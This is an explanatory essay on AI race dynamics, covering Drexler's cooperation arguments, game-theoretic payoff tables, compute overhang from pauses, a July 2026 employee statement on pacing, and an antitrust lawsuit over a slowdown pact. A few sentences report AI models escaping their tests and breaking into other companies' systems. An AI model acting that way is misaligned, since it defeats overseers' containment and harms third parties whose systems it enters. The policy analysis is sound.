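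Developers may also ignore the recommended order. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* notes that AI companies can largely choose what to automate first, and expects international competition to favour chips, cyberattacks and military technology. Drexler adds that researchers advance their careers by improving familiar test scores, which gives them little reason to build tools for an uncertain future. According to Nielsen, markets encourage safety when a product visibly harms its buyers. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed or falls on other people, as it would if a customer used an AI model to attack a hospital.

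Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up protective tools to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because anyone can start building a better disease detector, for example, without persuading the rest of the world to stop something. They concede that companies might soon have built the same tool anyway, but think a temporary lead can still be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time.

Safety work can also speed up the capabilities it is meant to make safe. Companies often say they need to build more advanced systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this argument but considers the approach destabilising, because aligning one company's system does not align the systems its rivals build with the same techniques. Automated alignment research carries a similar risk, since agents that can improve a model's honesty may also be able to improve its abilities.

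Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of getting a tool sooner against the preparation time lost if AI as a whole also advances sooner. They expect negotiation tools to have very little effect on general progress, while automated research in one field could help automate others. If a project brings a defence forward by six months and the corresponding attack forward by two, defenders gain four months on the attack, but everyone preparing for other dangers may lose two months of preparation. If a project brought both forward by six months, the defenders' lead would be unchanged and everyone else could lose half a year.

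## Does incremental development favour racing, cooperation or slowing down?

A company that builds a disease detector before a better chatbot may lose customers to a competitor that builds the chatbot first. Its freedom to choose what to build first depends partly on how close its competitors are. Hanson expected gradual progress to keep competitors close, but Drexler thinks a company whose private research tools improve quickly could pull far ahead without any breakthrough.

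### Leaders and followers

Suppose one developer's software is twice as good as another's. Because the leader has better research tools, it doubles the quality of its software every four months, while the follower takes six. If neither learns anything from the other, the leader's software is eight times as good after two years. Now suppose that published papers, former employees and the leader's own products let the follower close half of the remaining gap, measured in doublings, every six months. After two years, the leader's software is only about 1.4 times as good. In this example, the size of the lead depends more on how well the leader keeps its methods secret than on how much faster it improves its software.

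A lead can also grow or shrink when both developers work in complete secrecy with equal staff and chips. Suppose both follow the growth equation for fully automated software research, but one starts two months late, and the leader's software doubles in that time. If each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, then after ten doublings the leader's software is about 3.5 times as good as the other's. If each doubling takes 1.07 times as long, it is only about 1.5 times as good. Power would therefore tend to concentrate if doublings get faster, and to spread if diminishing returns slow them down.

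Drexler points out that concentration can be useful for policy, because a government can control one leading developer more easily than twenty. Alternatively, different organisations could hold capabilities that are useful only together, which would make them depend on one another and let each see what the others were doing.

### Dividing a much larger total

Drexler (2018) made a case for cooperation in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London. He argued that competitors have much less reason to fight over shares of resources if AI is about to multiply the total. A later essay with the same title sets out the reasoning, which assumes that the value of resources is logarithmic, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million.

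Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources. They can share future growth equally, or one can try to take 90 per cent of the new total. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and both keep what they have now. The table measures value in doublings of each power's present resources.

| Growth in total resources | Value of an equal share | Value of a 90% share | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
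|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 4.2 | 20% |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 19.9 | 20.8 | 4% |

With thousandfold growth, an equal share is worth 9.97 doublings and a 90 per cent share is worth 10.81. If p is the risk of failure, trying for the larger share is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × 10.81 exceeds 9.97, which requires p to be below about 8 per cent. The larger share adds 0.85 doublings in every row, but a power stands to lose more as growth increases.

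The result depends heavily on how bad failure would be. If a failed attempt led to a war that left each side with a tenth of its present resources, the limit would fall to 6 per cent. If the loser ended up with a tenth of the enlarged total, the limit would rise to 27 per cent. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger against a race that could end in war or loss of control than against one whose worst outcome is second place.

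### When a larger share still matters

The later essay concedes in a footnote that the argument requires, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. This is awkward for a development-oriented model, in which resources would grow step by step. If a government looks only one doubling ahead, an equal share is worth 1 doubling and a 90 per cent share about 1.85, so it would accept a risk of up to 46 per cent for the larger share. It would be more careful if it counted all the later growth it might lose, but it would have to believe in that growth first. In his talk, Drexler said that politicians could not yet seriously discuss such prospects. He proposed that researchers prepare policies in advance, to be used once events had discredited the old assumptions.

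Not everyone values resources logarithmically. An actor that valued every unit equally, such as a company trying to maximise profit, would accept a 44 per cent risk of losing the thousandfold growth. People may be more cautious than logarithmic valuation implies. According to the essay, someone living on $100,000 a year would probably care more about doubling that than about doubling $100 million.

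Growth alone does not satisfy an actor that cares only about having more than its rival. Drexler suggests that people could keep their relative positions while everyone became richer. In his example, billionaires build starships and the poor own orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a country content to stay second, but not two countries that both want to be first. He also admits that the desire for power over other people remains a problem.

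Fear of falling behind may be a bigger obstacle than greed. Suppose each government thinks that falling behind would mean being dominated, and that this would be no better than losing all the growth. Racing carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and if both sides race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows how much each combination of choices is worth to one government, again in doublings.

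| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10.0 | 0 |
| Government races | 8.7 | 4.3 |

Each side does best by holding back if the other does and racing if it doesn't. The government should hold back only if it is at least 77 per cent sure that its rival will too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. That would be true here if the risk of disaster were 5 per cent instead of 20, so people who disagree only about how dangerous AI is can reasonably disagree about whether trust would be enough to stop a race.

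### Uncertainty about who would win

Drexler's second argument for cooperation is that nobody can be confident of winning. His May 2025 essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* lists the reasons. New algorithms can suddenly reduce the computing power a rival needs, and automated research makes such surprises more likely. Spies may already have stolen the leader's methods. In an operation known as Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers spent years inside critical American infrastructure before anyone discovered them in 2023. New weapons also perform unpredictably in their first real war, as tanks and machine guns did in the First World War, and nobody has seen a war between advanced AI systems.

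Drexler thinks confidence would be dangerous too. A nuclear power that believed it was about to lose might see losing as a threat to its existence. It could, for example, explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea. The electromagnetic pulse would disable data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the response would be no worse.

This is a strong argument against counting on victory, but a government can race without expecting to win. In the table above, it races whenever it is less than 77 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Secret research makes it harder to be that sure, so uncertainty could encourage the race Drexler wants to prevent.

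### Verification and defence

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that sharing abundance addresses the motives for conflict but would not make anyone safe. In a "security dilemma", each side arms to protect itself, which frightens the other into arming too. Drexler thinks countries could escape this only if they built defences that were useless for attack and could verify that their rivals were not preparing to attack.

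For verification, Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes "structured transparency", in which rivals agree to reveal particular facts and keep the rest secret. He applies this to arms control and to oversight within a country. For instance, a monitor in a data centre might report, without copying the model or its code, whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size. Each country would have to trust the monitor's hardware and software and be sure that the other had no secret data centre.

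The order in which he expects technologies to develop creates another problem. He predicts provably secure software first, then reliable systems for transparency, then a vast increase in manufacturing, and finally mass production of defensive weapons, which depends on all the others. Countries would therefore have to get through the most dangerous part of the race before they had the means to make cooperation fully safe.

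Drexler proposes a "late pivot", in which governments keep competing for now while analysts work out agreements and defensive plans that leaders could adopt when the pressure becomes great enough. He thinks military strength could also help persuade rivals to cooperate. The plan is more realistic than one that requires immediate trust, but a country can't easily tell whether a rival is preparing to pivot or to win. Starting with small joint projects, such as testing verification methods, would help because a government could do these without giving up its lead.

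### The case for keeping a lead

Supporters of racing argue first that weakness is dangerous. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that AI will profoundly change what determines military power, and that much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. Without an enforceable agreement, a democracy that stopped developing AI could not be sure that authoritarian governments would stop too. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, since its open-weight models are catching up.

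A lead can also improve safety by giving a developer more time to test its model. A company six months ahead of everyone else could spend four months testing and still release first, while a company one week ahead could not. This is the best safety argument for having a lead, but it holds only if the leader uses the time this way. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that developers will often be willing to use up their whole lead.

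The argument also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. OpenAI was among the leaders in 2026, but its models still escaped from their tests. A country that won the race with a system it could not contain would be the first to have an accident. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China, treats the race itself as one possible source of the greatest risk.

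### The case for slowing down

The simplest case for slowing down is that safety research is behind and needs time to catch up. AI Safety Newsletter reports on a 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates.

A ban on the most general systems could still allow some progress. *Keep The Future Human* argues for limits on computing power that would permit narrow tools, such as those that recognise speech or predict scientific results. Biologists could then have much better tools without anyone building an artificial biologist. This resembles Drexler's services, but Drexler expects customers to have little need for broader systems, whereas the limits would prevent developers from building them. Foundation models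 make it harder to separate narrow systems from general ones, because one large model now supplies many of the narrow services.

Extra time may also be more useful now than it used to be. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz had thought that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best safety researchers, and now thinks that six extra months might decide the outcome. By this reasoning, the most useful time to pause is when AI can do a lot of safety research but isn't yet very dangerous. Developers would have to recognise that moment and keep using powerful models during the pause.

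### Stored-up compute

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt if companies kept adding chips while they were forbidden to train larger models. Dean Ball warned of a similar "capabilities overhang" in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, though he was writing about companies being about to open data centres far larger than any they had used before, not about a pause.

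Suppose the computing power available for training quadruples every year. Without a pause, developers train a model with 4 times today's compute after one year and another with 16 times after two. If they stop training for two years but keep buying chips, their next model can use 16 times today's compute, so the pause eliminates the intermediate model and barely delays the larger one. Better algorithms would add to the jump. Ball cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. If that continued during the pause, effective compute would rise 256-fold between one model and the next.

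This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to learn from small failures, because the intermediate model might have revealed a problem while it was still manageable. But the jump doesn't make the most powerful model arrive sooner. Safety researchers still have two years to work, although they have to study weaker models during that time.

The size of the jump also depends on the rules of the pause. Companies pay for chips partly with money from investors who expect better models, so they would probably buy fewer chips during a long pause. If compute only doubled each year, the first model after the pause would use 4 times as much compute as the last one before it, instead of 16 times as much. An agreement could also let training runs grow in steps, with tests between them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a short ban on training than against a slowdown that also covers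 chips and stays in force as training resumes.

### The statement of July 2026

AI companies began to discuss these ideas seriously in 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to pause development, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI joined it in calling for an international watchdog. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary.

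The signatories wanted an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to one count that Mowshowitz quotes. Those figures don't measure support among the rest of the staff, who may not have seen the statement or may not have wanted to sign it, but the number of senior signatories is good evidence that people leading the race were worried about it.

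Mowshowitz thinks the modest request was wise because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all support it. Nate Soares, who wants development to stop, called the wording too soft. He objected that better security and oversight would do little to restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, describes the difficulty in *Import AI 467* as a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain from a slower pace but nobody wants to go first.

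In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the leading AI companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Other proposals would give governments more information or power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes governments as very slow to act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, which opposes him, he wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. A test before public release would come too late for automated research, though, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI addresses this directly by proposing that companies disclose more about how they train their best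 models and use them internally, so that voters and politicians can decide on the pace of development.

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors, especially those that release open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei replied that his company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers, including itself. Both could be right about the same rule, since a requirement for expensive tests might delay Anthropic by a month but keep a poorer competitor out of the market.

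### The antitrust dispute

An agreement between AI companies to slow down can look like a cartel, because customers keep paying the same subscription while the companies avoid the expense of competing to improve the product. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, even for good reasons.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want three times their losses in damages and a court order to stop it. Their case centres on three statements. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the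 company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and includes no internal documents. It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Public support for a slower pace is weak evidence of an agreement, since several companies could reach the same opinion independently. The talks between the companies are more relevant, but companies can discuss how to stop models escaping without agreeing on when to train new ones.

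Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked both for more regulation and for permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect their position from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the proposed exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

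These critics are right that safety and competition conflict here. If the leading companies slow down alone, smaller developers will catch up and the frontier will soon move again. If the agreement also restrains smaller developers, it will protect the leaders' position. Companies could avoid part of the problem by sharing only safety methods, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to do so than the debate over a waiver suggests. But better safety methods would not remove the pressure to move quickly. The plaintiffs stress that no government agency ordered the companies to slow down. A public limit on every developer would largely answer that complaint, and it is closer to what the employees requested in July than a private agreement among their employers would be.
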